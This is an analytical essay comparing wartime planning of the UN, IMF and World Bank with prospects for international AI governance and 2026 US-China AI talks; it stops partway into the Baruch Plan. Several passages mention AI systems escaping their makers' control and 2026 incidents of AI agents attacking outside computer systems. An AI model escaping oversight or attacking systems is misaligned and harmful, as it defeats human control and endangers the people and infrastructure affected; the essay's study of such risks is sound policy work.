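# What made 1940s planning of international institutions possible, and whether AI governance has the same conditions

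## What was planned between 1939 and 1945, and how to judge why it worked

The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank began as documents that officials, most of them American or British, wrote during the Second World War. The United Nations was to keep the peace, the IMF to steady exchange rates, and the World Bank to make long-term loans for reconstruction and development. Governments had the founding texts before Japan surrendered in September 1945, and all three organisations still exist. They are the best-known success of advance drafting, which means designing an international institution and writing its text before governments are ready to adopt it.

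The officials who planned the postwar institutions had seen the League of Nations fail. The victors of the First World War founded it in 1920 to prevent another war, but the United States never joined, and in the 1930s the League could not stop Japan, Italy or Germany. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state who ran much of the American planning, thought one of President Woodrow Wilson's greatest mistakes was not reaching firm agreements about the peace before the fighting ended, as O'Sullivan shows in *Sumner Welles, Postwar Planning and the Quest for a New World Order*.

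The episode now interests people who work on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies steer the development of AI). Van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote *Research note on the UN Charter* because many people expect advanced AI to lead to some kind of international agreement. The note is rough, and by their own account it took twenty hours and no specialist has reviewed it. Archival sources differ from it on a few points.

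### The drafting, year by year

Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department official who became the main author of the American plans, began work on them in 1939. The department formed its first postwar committee, with fifteen members, at the start of 1940. According to *Instrumental Internationalism* (Wertheim 2019), the members agreed that the United States would probably never join anything like the League, and they sketched separate regional bodies instead. One planner confessed that he had destroyed his drafts of a world order because they kept coming out too specific. In February the department cabled its missions in neutral countries to propose an exchange of views on postwar problems (US State Department, *Approach of the United States to neutral countries*), but it then dropped the idea because of the war. The committee had built its plans around a conference of neutrals. When Germany overran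 western Europe in May, such a conference no longer made sense, and the committee disbanded.

For the next year and a half the Council on Foreign Relations, a private association of foreign-policy experts, did much of the planning on the department's behalf. Its members thought mainly about American military power and a close partnership with Britain. The idea of a world organisation open to every state came back into favour only in 1942.

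Two declarations came in between. Roosevelt and Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of war aims, in August 1941. On 1 January 1942, three weeks after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor had brought the United States into the war, the Allies signed the Declaration by United Nations, which used "United Nations" as the name of their wartime alliance. They promised to fight on together and make no separate peace. The United Nations lists 26 original signatories and 21 later ones.

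Serious drafting started that summer. Welles set up a subcommittee on international organisation, which met weekly from 17 July 1942. It held 45 meetings, over nine months according to Van der Merwe and Hadshar, or until June 1943 according to O'Sullivan, who worked from the department's planning files. The members went through the League's founding treaty article by article to find out what had gone wrong. By late October they had an outline with an executive committee of four great powers, a general council of all members, an international police force and a long list of agencies, including a commission to stabilise exchange rates. Roosevelt, absorbed in the war, had asked Welles for "baskets" of alternative solutions to choose from later. In March 1943 Welles briefed him on a draft, and the next day Roosevelt presented it to Anthony Eden, the visiting British foreign secretary, as the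 kind of organisation he wanted.

In October 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared in Moscow that they would set up a general international organisation as soon as practicable. Welles had resigned by then, and a new group in the State Department took over the planning. It decided on 9 December to write a fresh draft and finished it on 23 December, at its tenth meeting. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, sent the draft to Roosevelt on 29 December, and Roosevelt initialled it "OK FDR" on 3 February 1944.

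That draft, which survives in the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, is recognisably the United Nations: a small executive council with permanent seats for the four powers, a general assembly of all members, an international court, and further agencies as needed. On the hardest points, the drafters wrote out alternative versions, some of them in square brackets, instead of choosing one. The council could have four members, or seven, or anything up to fifteen. Its decisions on the use of force would need the agreement of either all the permanent members or three-quarters of them, with three different rules for what obligations a dissenting power would then have to the others. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe the great-power veto as already part of this draft, which is true of the main text but leaves out the bracketed alternative.

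Delegates from 44 nations met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944 and adopted plans for the IMF and the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, now the core of the World Bank. From 21 August to 7 October the great powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, to settle the design of the United Nations. They met in two rounds because the Soviet delegation refused to negotiate with the Chinese as equals. The delegates published their proposals on 9 October without a voting rule for the Security Council, formerly called the executive council, because they could not agree whether a great power might veto action in a dispute to which it was a party. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the question at Yalta in February 1945 by agreeing that a permanent member could block decisions but not discussion. Fifty countries took part in the San Francisco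 conference, which opened on 25 April, and their delegates signed the Charter of the United Nations on 26 June.

The drafts that led to the Charter span closer to three years than five, and the committee of 1940 left no usable plan. Andrew Ehrhardt, a historian of the British planning, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Dumbarton Oaks* (2024) that the American plans of spring 1944 came out of nearly five years of continuous debate, and the debate may have lasted that long.

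### Four measures of success

Whether all this worked depends on the measure. People tend to confuse four of them: whether the text was ready when governments needed it, whether governments adopted it largely as drafted, whether the main powers ratified it (formally accepted it as binding), and whether it lasted.

Both projects were ready in time for the peace. The Charter was complete seven weeks after Germany's surrender and ten weeks before Japan's, and the Bretton Woods texts had been finished a year earlier. The IMF, however, was designed for different postwar conditions from those that arose. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment describes how Europe ran out of means to pay for imports in 1947 and how the IMF held back for fear of exhausting its resources. The United States stepped in with the Marshall Plan, an aid programme that nobody had drafted at Bretton Woods.

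The United Nations again scores high on adoption, if the measure is whether the plan's basic structure survived. UN Chronicle's *The Story of the Charter* (2025), a reprint of the UN's own 1947 account, lists many additions made at the San Francisco conference, including a preamble, a declaration on colonial territories, a Trusteeship Council to oversee some of them, a higher rank for the Economic and Social Council, and wider powers for the General Assembly. Ehrhardt judges that the Charter's basic structure and functions stayed virtually the same as in the Dumbarton Oaks text. Both descriptions are right, and together they suggest that the smaller states could add to the design but could not change its core. For Bretton Woods, the score depends on whose draft is compared with the final agreement. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led for Britain, had wanted an international currency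 and an automatic rule making countries with trade surpluses share the cost of correcting imbalances, and the negotiators removed both.

Countries ratified the Charter quickly. The US Senate consented on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2, and the Charter came into force on 24 October, once the five permanent members and 24 other signatories had ratified it, according to the US State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor*. The Bretton Woods agreements did less well, since the Soviet Union took part in the negotiations but never ratified them. A planned third institution, the International Trade Organization, was never created because of opposition in the US Congress and the British Parliament, and a narrower agreement on tariffs took its place.

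The institutions score lower on lasting, because an organisation can survive after it stops doing the job its founders gave it. The United Nations now has 193 members, and van der Merwe and Hadshar count only five amendments to its Charter, all made between 1965 and 1973 to accommodate its growth after decolonisation. But its planned armed forces never came into being. Members were to supply troops, and a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, was to coordinate them. The American drafters had stated in December 1943 that their entire plan rested on two assumptions: that the four powers would keep the peace with each other and cooperate, and that each would be willing to use force against aggressors. The first assumption failed with the Cold War, and by 1948 the committee was effectively defunct.

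The IMF's record has a similar gap. Its members had agreed to let holders of their currencies exchange them freely for trade, but the western European countries managed this only in the late 1950s. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, on which the exchange-rate system depended. From the 1980s the IMF and the World Bank pressed borrowers to open up to foreign capital, though the founders had wanted to secure each state's right to control it.

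So it is hard to say when the Bretton Woods system existed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the first major study declared the system dead by 1949, one of today's leading scholars thinks it did not begin until the late 1950s, and others believe it is still running. This matters because politicians keep asking for a "new Bretton Woods moment". Janet Yellen, as US treasury secretary, and the heads of the United Nations and the IMF have all appealed to the precedent. The conference took place in July 1944, but the working order that people remember took another fifteen years to develop and required many bodies that nobody had planned there.

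Wertheim similarly warns that reading the creation of the United Nations back into 1941 makes the planning look steadier than it was. The 1947 account presents the Atlantic Charter as a commitment to create an international organisation and each later declaration as the next step towards it. But the Charter mentioned only a "permanent system of general security", and in 1941 many American planners preferred to do without a world body.

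### Five conditions and a single case

Even with these deductions the achievement is large, and writers usually credit five conditions for it. The Allies were fighting a shared enemy outside their coalition. The United States had hegemony, meaning enough power to set terms and to pay or press others to accept them. Planners had years of lead time. Everyone expected new arrangements to take effect after a recognisable event, the end of the war. And the dominant state had a motive to constrain itself as well as others, as the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued. An official mandate to draft, agreement among experts, and consent at home are not on this list but may have mattered as much.

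An enabling condition is a circumstance that made success more likely, though it need not be necessary or sufficient. The 1945 case alone cannot show which of the five conditions were enabling, because all five were present at once. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the 1940s are an example of only one. The conditions that mattered could be any of 31 sets, from a single condition to all five, and the success of 1945 fits every set equally well. It also fits the view that none of the five mattered and something else explains it. Counting the United Nations and the IMF as two successes adds little evidence, because the same few governments founded both within a year of each other, during the same war.

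The conditions were also connected. The war provided an enemy, wrecked the economies of America's competitors and had to end some day, so a historian cannot easily imagine one of these conditions without the others.

The committee of 1940 came to nothing, although it had official backing, some time, and the end of a war to plan for. It lacked an American stake in the fighting and any leverage over the peace. This suggests that time and an expected end to the war are not enough, but only weakly, because too much else changed between 1940 and 1942. Some plans also failed when all five conditions seemed to hold. Welles wanted strong regional councils, a real military arm and international trusteeship over every colony, and he got none of them.

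Comparison with other cases has to do the rest. For each condition there are four things to find out:

1. What work did it do in the 1940s? "It helped" is too vague. A condition might have brought rivals to the table, or paid for their consent, or fixed a date.
2. Are there cases that separate it from the others, where it was present and they were absent, or the reverse?
3. Does AI governance have it?
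4. If not, what else could do that work? A substitute can be quite different in kind from the condition that it replaces.

Answering the third question requires some idea of what an international AI institution would do. It might set limits on how developers train or release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It might inspect laboratories and data centres to check compliance. It might collect reports of accidents and misuse and warn other governments, or give countries that don't build frontier systems access to them or a share of the income. A state gives up little by passing on a warning, but admitting foreign inspectors to a leading company's data centre exposes commercial and military secrets, so a condition that hardly matters for warnings may be indispensable for inspections. Drafting such an institution in advance means writing articles on who belongs,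 how members vote, what inspectors may see, who pays, and what brings the text into force, before governments are ready to sign. Where the drafters cannot know what governments will accept, they can write out the alternatives side by side, as their predecessors did in December 1943.

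## A shared enemy, and whether a shared danger can replace it

From 1941, four things made Germany a shared enemy of the Allies. Its government meant to conquer or cripple each of them. It was outside their coalition, so they could plan against it without planning against one another. None of them could do better by switching to its side. And they had a better chance of beating it if they pooled their ships, money and troops.

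A shared danger threatens rivals alike, but unlike a shared enemy, it need not come from a hostile actor. For example, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted an accidental nuclear war, but either could have caused one. Unlike wartime allies, who face a threat from outside, rivals who face a shared danger are often its source. People who expect advanced AI to bring governments together as the war did are assuming that a shared danger can have the same effect as a shared enemy, so it helps to know exactly what effect the shared enemy had.

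### What the enemy did for the Allies

Even in 1942, the Allies did not have quite the same enemies. In the Declaration by United Nations that January, each government promised to use its full resources against those members of the Tripartite Pact (the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan) "with which such government is at war", and not to make a separate armistice or peace. The quoted qualification suited the Soviet Union, which was fighting Germany but stayed out of the war with Japan until August 1945.

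The allies promised not to make a separate peace because they feared a repeat of the First World War, when Russia left in March 1918 and Germany moved divisions west to attack the French and the British. Each ally would be in more danger if another stopped fighting. The Declaration set no penalty for leaving. The great powers kept their word mainly because Germany offered them nothing they could trust, and Roosevelt's demand for unconditional surrender in January 1943 left even less to bargain over.

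The war also mostly settled who belonged in the new institution, which drafters normally have to argue about. The four great powers signed the Declaration by United Nations first and 22 other governments followed the next day, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar, and the same four later claimed permanent seats on the Security Council. Eight of the signatories were governments in exile. At Yalta the three leaders opened the San Francisco conference to states that had joined the Allies by 1 March 1945, so Turkey and Egypt declared war in late February. The Charter then counted as a founding member any state that had either attended the conference or signed the Declaration. Poland qualified as a signatory, having missed San Francisco because the great powers could not agree on who governed it. The Charter still contains clauses about "enemy" states, though the General Assembly called them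 obsolete in 1995.

The war also gave officials practice in working together. From early 1942 the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee of American and British service heads, directed the western war from Washington, and joint boards shared out shipping, munitions, raw materials and food. In November 1943, 44 governments founded a relief agency for liberated countries, which gave many of them their first experience of a common council and budget. But the Soviet Union never sat on the Combined Chiefs, so its officers had no wartime experience of such a committee when they joined the Military Staff Committee created by the Charter.

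Finally, the war made it risky for the Allies to press their disputes with one another. They put off questions about Poland's borders, the Baltic states that Moscow had annexed in 1940, and the future of the British Empire. They postponed smaller disputes too. At Dumbarton Oaks the Soviet delegation asked for a seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics, and the others deferred the request until Yalta, where Stalin accepted three seats in all. Postponing these disputes let the drafters finish the text, but they had to guess how the great powers would behave once they no longer needed each other to win the war.

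### Before the war and after the victory

American officials were planning two years before their country entered the war, so they did not need an enemy of their own to start. But they did not return to the idea of a world organisation until 1942, once the United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side.

The Soviet Union is the hardest test of the idea that a shared enemy brings states together. It joined the League in 1934, when fear of Germany and Japan was growing, which suggests that the prospect of a shared enemy can be enough to bring a suspicious power into an institution. But in August 1939 it signed a pact with Berlin and took eastern Poland and the Baltic states as its share. The League expelled it that December for invading Finland. In November 1940 the Soviet foreign minister went to Berlin to discuss joining the Tripartite Pact, and Moscow later sent its conditions,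 but Hitler never replied. Until June 1941 the Soviet Union gained from siding with Germany, and German hostility to the western powers was not enough to bring it to their side. The coalition became possible when Germany attacked the Soviet Union and ended that option.

The alliance broke down soon after the victory. In January 1946, at the Security Council's first session, Iran complained about Soviet troops on its territory. The Soviet Union cast the first veto a month later, over a resolution on French and British troops in Syria and Lebanon. The United States cast no veto until 1970, although for much of that time it could usually win votes without one. Van der Merwe and Hadshar are therefore wrong to write that within a couple of years both superpowers were using the veto on matters other than war and peace. The Baruch Plan, the American plan for international control of atomic energy,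 failed in 1946 over Soviet opposition.

The Military Staff Committee, defunct by 1948, failed over the more specific question of how much military force each member should contribute, which the Charter had left to later agreements. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members to supply equal forces of each kind, which would have limited the total to what the weakest could match. The others wanted contributions that were comparable overall, so that a naval power could send ships and a land power troops. The dispute reflected a fear that one side would use the force against the other or station it near the other's territory.

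These cases suggest that rivals needed a shared enemy to sign an agreement, though officials could write drafts without one. Rivals would not sit down together and sign while one of them had a better offer elsewhere. The timing fits, since delegates signed the Charter while Japan was still fighting. Afterwards, the great powers kept to the parts of the Charter that required little of them, such as meeting and debating under the protection of a veto, but not to the parts that required each to trust the others with an army.

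### Rivals who cooperated without an enemy

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, by the usual account, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The "hotline" was a teleprinter circuit, because written messages gave each side time to think and translate. The memorandum did not define the emergencies the link was for, but it committed each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and an annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. American and Soviet leaders first used the link in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, after Kennedy had died and Khrushchev had lost office.

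The superpowers later settled what counted as an incident, agreeing in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. That agreement is a closer precedent for warnings about AI than the hotline is.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons went further. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva, and in August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspection, and states that had them promised not to transfer them to others and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The two countries negotiated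 the treaty while American troops were fighting Soviet-backed North Vietnam. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the US Senate's consent until March 1969, and the treaty came into force in 1970.

The superpowers had a chance to treat a country that was about to get the bomb as a shared enemy, and they did not take it. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act, or let the United States act, against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested a bomb in 1964 and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, the same year as France. Moscow was willing to write a general rule with Washington, but not to side with Washington against a particular country, even one that Moscow had fallen out with.

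So a shared danger can lead rivals to agree on a communication link and on rules whose burden falls mostly on others. They took much longer to accept limits on themselves that foreigners could check. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. The superpowers first accepted on-site inspections of their own missile bases in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis.

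### Can dangerous AI take the enemy's place?

The argument that it can has four premises:

1. The American and Chinese governments both believe that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. The danger would harm the winner of a race to build it as well as the loser.
3. Neither country can remove the danger alone.
4. Cooperating costs each of them less than the harm that it would prevent.

If all four are true, each government has its own reason to cooperate, whatever it thinks of the other.

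There is decent evidence that the US and Chinese governments both believe AI poses some danger, although part of that evidence comes from advocates. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished in July by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, argues for a compact that a think tank was about to propose. It identifies four worries shared by very different governments: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Some of the evidence is about rules, which are harder to fake than speeches. A Chinese standards framework has a separate tier for systems trained with around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and in June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government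 up to 30 days of access to certain models before release.

Belief in the danger is uneven inside each government, and the American scheme is voluntary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" and opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The GCSP article acknowledges that loss of control is the most debated of its four risks. But how much belief is necessary depends on the institution. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not have to agree on how likely nuclear war was, only that it could start by mistake. There is good evidence that governments believe that much about AI, but they would need to believe a great deal more to open a laboratory to foreign inspectors.

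It is less clear that the danger would harm the winner. On 20 November Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) A system out of its makers' control would harm them too, but a government can accept this and still race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it counts winning as a gain of 10, losing as a loss of 10, a joint halt as zero, and a disaster that strikes both countries as a loss of 100. With even odds of winning, the race is worse than a halt at any risk of disaster. A government that gives itself a nine in ten chance of winning expects to gain 8 if there is no disaster, and it will prefer the race as long as it puts the risk of disaster below about 7 per cent. Much of the willingness to race therefore comes from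 confidence in one's lead, and both governments can be confident at once.

On the same numbers, if China will race regardless and one racer is as likely to cause a disaster as two, the United States gains nothing by stopping alone, because it would lose the race and run the same risk. Since neither side can remove the danger alone, each has a reason to want a joint halt but also a reason not to stop first. The wartime allies faced a milder version of this problem, because leaving the coalition meant making a deal with Hitler, which was no longer attractive after June 1941. A country would leave an AI agreement by quietly continuing profitable work that its companies already want to do.

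Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who led the AI talks with China, argues that the best defence against dangerous foreign models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, the United States can reduce the danger on its own, and export controls on advanced chips are another way to do so. A lead does help against attacks by other people's models, but it does not help a country whose own model fails, and it cannot stop an accident in a Chinese laboratory from spreading. Trump has said that no third country is close to the United States and China. If so, an agreement between the two would cover most of the danger for now, and would be a simpler bargain than the one among the 47 signatories of the wartime Declaration.

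The sacrifices involved in cooperating vary more than the argument allows. Warning others about an accident requires little sacrifice, but a limit on training could make a company lose its lead, and Trump has said that he is open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The sacrifices are also immediate, while the harm may never happen. The GCSP article responds that states start with narrow, practical measures and expand from there, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. The nuclear record partly supports this, although the process took decades, and the two superpowers were much closer to equal by the time they accepted inspectors.

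### Three different dangers

"Dangerous AI" covers at least three things, and each has a different share of the features that made Germany useful as an enemy.

| | Hostile | Outside the coalition | No profit in joining it | Pooled effort helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after June 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems that escape control | Perhaps in effect | No, the members build them | No, racing pays until something fails | Yes, in testing and warning |
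| Non-state groups that misuse AI | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| The rival state and its AI | Yes, in each side's view | No | No, other countries can trade with both | Only within each bloc |

Terrorists and criminals come closest to being a shared enemy. In May, according to the GCSP article, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from such groups. Two rivals can agree to that without giving up anything they want to keep, much as the superpowers did when they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the protocol would do little about the other dangers, because it would not limit what the two leading states build for themselves. It could also easily become a rule that keeps the models from everyone else. And criminals are not always enemies of both sides, since states sometimes shelter criminal hackers who attack their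 rivals.

The argument that a shared danger can replace a shared enemy depends most on the risk of an AI system escaping control, because that is the danger most likely to hurt the winner of an AI race. It is also the danger least like a shared enemy, since it would start inside a member's own laboratory, and that member would know first and have a motive to keep quiet. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems show that such failures can happen, but not that a government would report one to its rival.

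Treating the rival as the enemy does produce cooperation, but that cooperation excludes the rival, so it is the wrong kind for this purpose. Fear of the Soviet Union brought a dozen states together in NATO in 1949. A similar group is already forming around AI. On 15 November 2026, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration includes joint work against theft and smuggling of the technology. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Four days later, Trump was in Shenzhen to talk to Xi about shared risks.

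The three dangers overlap in cyberattacks. The GCSP article lists cyberattacks first among common worries, but the attackers it mentions there are hostile states. When two governments both say they fear AI-enabled cyberattacks, each may mainly mean attacks by the other.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have got about as far as a shared danger took the United States and the Soviet Union in the spring of 1963, though in less detail. On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). This was a small case of governments setting a quarrel aside without a shared enemy forcing them to. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and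 benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two official texts side by side. They match almost word for word, but the White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it "AI". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use its term. The White House also expected the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council "in" November. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. The hotline memorandum also left emergencies undefined, but it had the annex. VOA, citing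 Reuters, reported that in mid-November the AI channel was still not operating and the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

That reliance on individuals is a weakness. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". In September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had already argued for more regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The Allies acquired that habit because they had a war to run every day. Officials get no practice from a channel they use only after an accident, which is a good reason for them to exchange something routine as well. Bessent said on 10 November that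 he expected the dialogue to include ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that China and the US should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that no details followed. The announcement was still a change of tone, since Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September.

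Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An automated system that chooses which incoming missile to shoot down first makes a military decision, but probably not a major one, so it would break the first rule but not the second. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. But the agreement does extend one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

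Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war, and that they should develop them now. Officials could start on this before their governments agree on anything further.

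In the same interview Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", blamed them for AI-based attacks, defended limits on chip sales and said that the United States must stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he saw no conflict between this and human control of major operations, which he said has "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about that, because neither country gains much from a machine that can start a war by itself, unless speed turns out to decide battles. Liao says that the Chinese military has sought AI partly to decide faster than its adversaries. Testing and inspection, however, are closely tied to competition, because a country that shows how it tests its models also reveals some of what they can do.

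At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing the risk, with no timetable. China still refuses three-way talks on cutting arsenals, saying its own is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A state that thinks it is behind can sincerely fear a shared danger and still reject limits that would keep it behind. If China sees itself that way in AI, its support for human control is weak evidence that it would accept a cap on training.

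The two presidents next planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said about two weeks beforehand that Xi would come, according to the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American hosts had reduced the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and built the agenda around deregulation, energy and new technology, including AI. The focus on deregulation made the summit a poor place to write new rules, so any progress on the incident channel was more likely to come from the two leaders' own meeting.

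## American dominance in 1945 and the distribution of power in AI

Two governments now lead in AI. In 1945 one government led in nearly everything that the postwar plans depended on, and many accounts treat this as the main reason why the plans succeeded. Dominance, or hegemony, has three parts, which do not always come together:

1. A lead in resources, such as output, gold, weapons or computing power.
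2. The means to pay or press particular governments. A state has these only if the others need something that it can supply or withhold.
3. Willingness to use both for common rules, when it could use them for its own advantage alone.

In the 1920s the United States was the world's largest economy and the European allies owed it money for the war, but it stayed out of the League of Nations and raised its tariffs in 1930.

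### Does cooperation need a leader?

Charles Kindleberger, an American economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s became so deep and lasted so long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his view, some country had to keep its market open to goods that others could not sell elsewhere, keep lending abroad, and supply cash in a banking panic. He doubted that two or three countries could share the job. Political scientists developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and orderly world economy needs a dominant state and decays as that state declines.

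The theory depends on the idea of a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not pay for it, such as steady exchange rates. Most states would rather wait for others to pay, but a very large state gets so much of the benefit that it will pay even if no other state contributes.

Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that rules can outlive the power that created them. By the 1970s the American share of world output had fallen and the dollar was no longer convertible to gold, yet the IMF and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade carried on. Keohane argued that an existing institution makes each new agreement easier to reach, because governments already know where to meet, what the rules are and who has kept past promises. Starting again would be harder than keeping what they have. He allowed that states with strong common interests might found an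 institution without a dominant state, but most of his evidence was about rules that American power had already put in place. That makes his reply less useful for AI, where there is hardly any institution to keep.

Duncan Snidal's objection bears more directly on founding an institution. *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) argues that a small group can do what one leader did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institution costs 60 a year and brings the world benefits worth 100. A state that receives 70 of them will pay for it alone. Two states that receive 40 each will not, but if they split the cost, each gains 10. Neither can leave the whole cost to the other, because the other would then stop paying too. If ten states receive 10 each, any seven could cover the cost and still gain, so each may hope to be among the three that pay nothing.

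Two powers can cooperate where a large group would not, but each will contribute only if it expects the other to, so they could wait for each other indefinitely. Snidal also noted that the theory blurs the distinction between a leader who contributes to the common good and one who makes others contribute. The United States did both in 1945.

### What American money bought

According to Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the United States held $20 billion of the world's $33 billion in gold reserves at the end of the war. The Federal Reserve's statistics also put American reserves at about $20 billion. Kennedy wrote that more than half of the world's manufacturing took place in the United States, and about a third of its production of goods of all kinds. A third is a safer guess than the often-claimed half for the American share of total world output in 1945. Angus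 Maddison estimated the share of world GDP at 27 per cent in 1950, the nearest postwar year for which he had a world total. The share was higher in 1945, because Europe had partly recovered by 1950.

The gold mattered most at Bretton Woods, because votes in the IMF depended largely on each country's subscription. The American subscription was $2.75 billion, or 31 per cent of the planned total. Changing any subscription required four-fifths of the votes, so the United States could block any change alone.

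Britain's signature shows how American leverage worked. In August 1945 President Truman ended Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States had supplied its allies during the war without immediate payment. Keynes warned the British cabinet of a "financial Dunkirk" and went to Washington in September hoping for about $5 billion as a gift or an interest-free loan. On 6 December he got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, plus $650 million to settle the Lend-Lease account. Both were repayable over fifty years from 1951.

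The loan required Britain to give up a protection in the Bretton Woods agreements. The IMF's articles gave every member a transitional period before it had to let foreigners convert its currency freely for trade, but Britain promised convertibility within a year of the loan's taking effect. It also agreed to support American proposals on trade. The government put the loan and the Bretton Woods agreements before the House of Commons together, shortly before the 31 December deadline for signing as an original member. The Commons approved the package by 345 votes to 98, and many Conservatives abstained. Few British politicians liked the terms, but only the United States could lend on that scale.

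American pressure got Britain to sign but did not secure lasting compliance. Britain made the pound convertible on 15 July 1947, holders rushed to exchange pounds for dollars, and the government suspended convertibility five weeks later with most of the loan gone. The United States then turned from pressure to aid and paid for the Marshall Plan.

The United States had less financial leverage over the Soviet Union than over Britain. Moscow asked for a $6 billion credit in January 1945, but the two governments never agreed on terms. The Soviet economy traded little with the rest of the world, so Stalin could do without both the credit and the IMF. The American lead was the same in both cases, but Britain needed American money more.

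### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. That March a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a plan drafted by David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator, and a group of scientists and executives. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and all dangerous atomic plants. Any such plant outside the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to present the plan, added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, when the controls were working.

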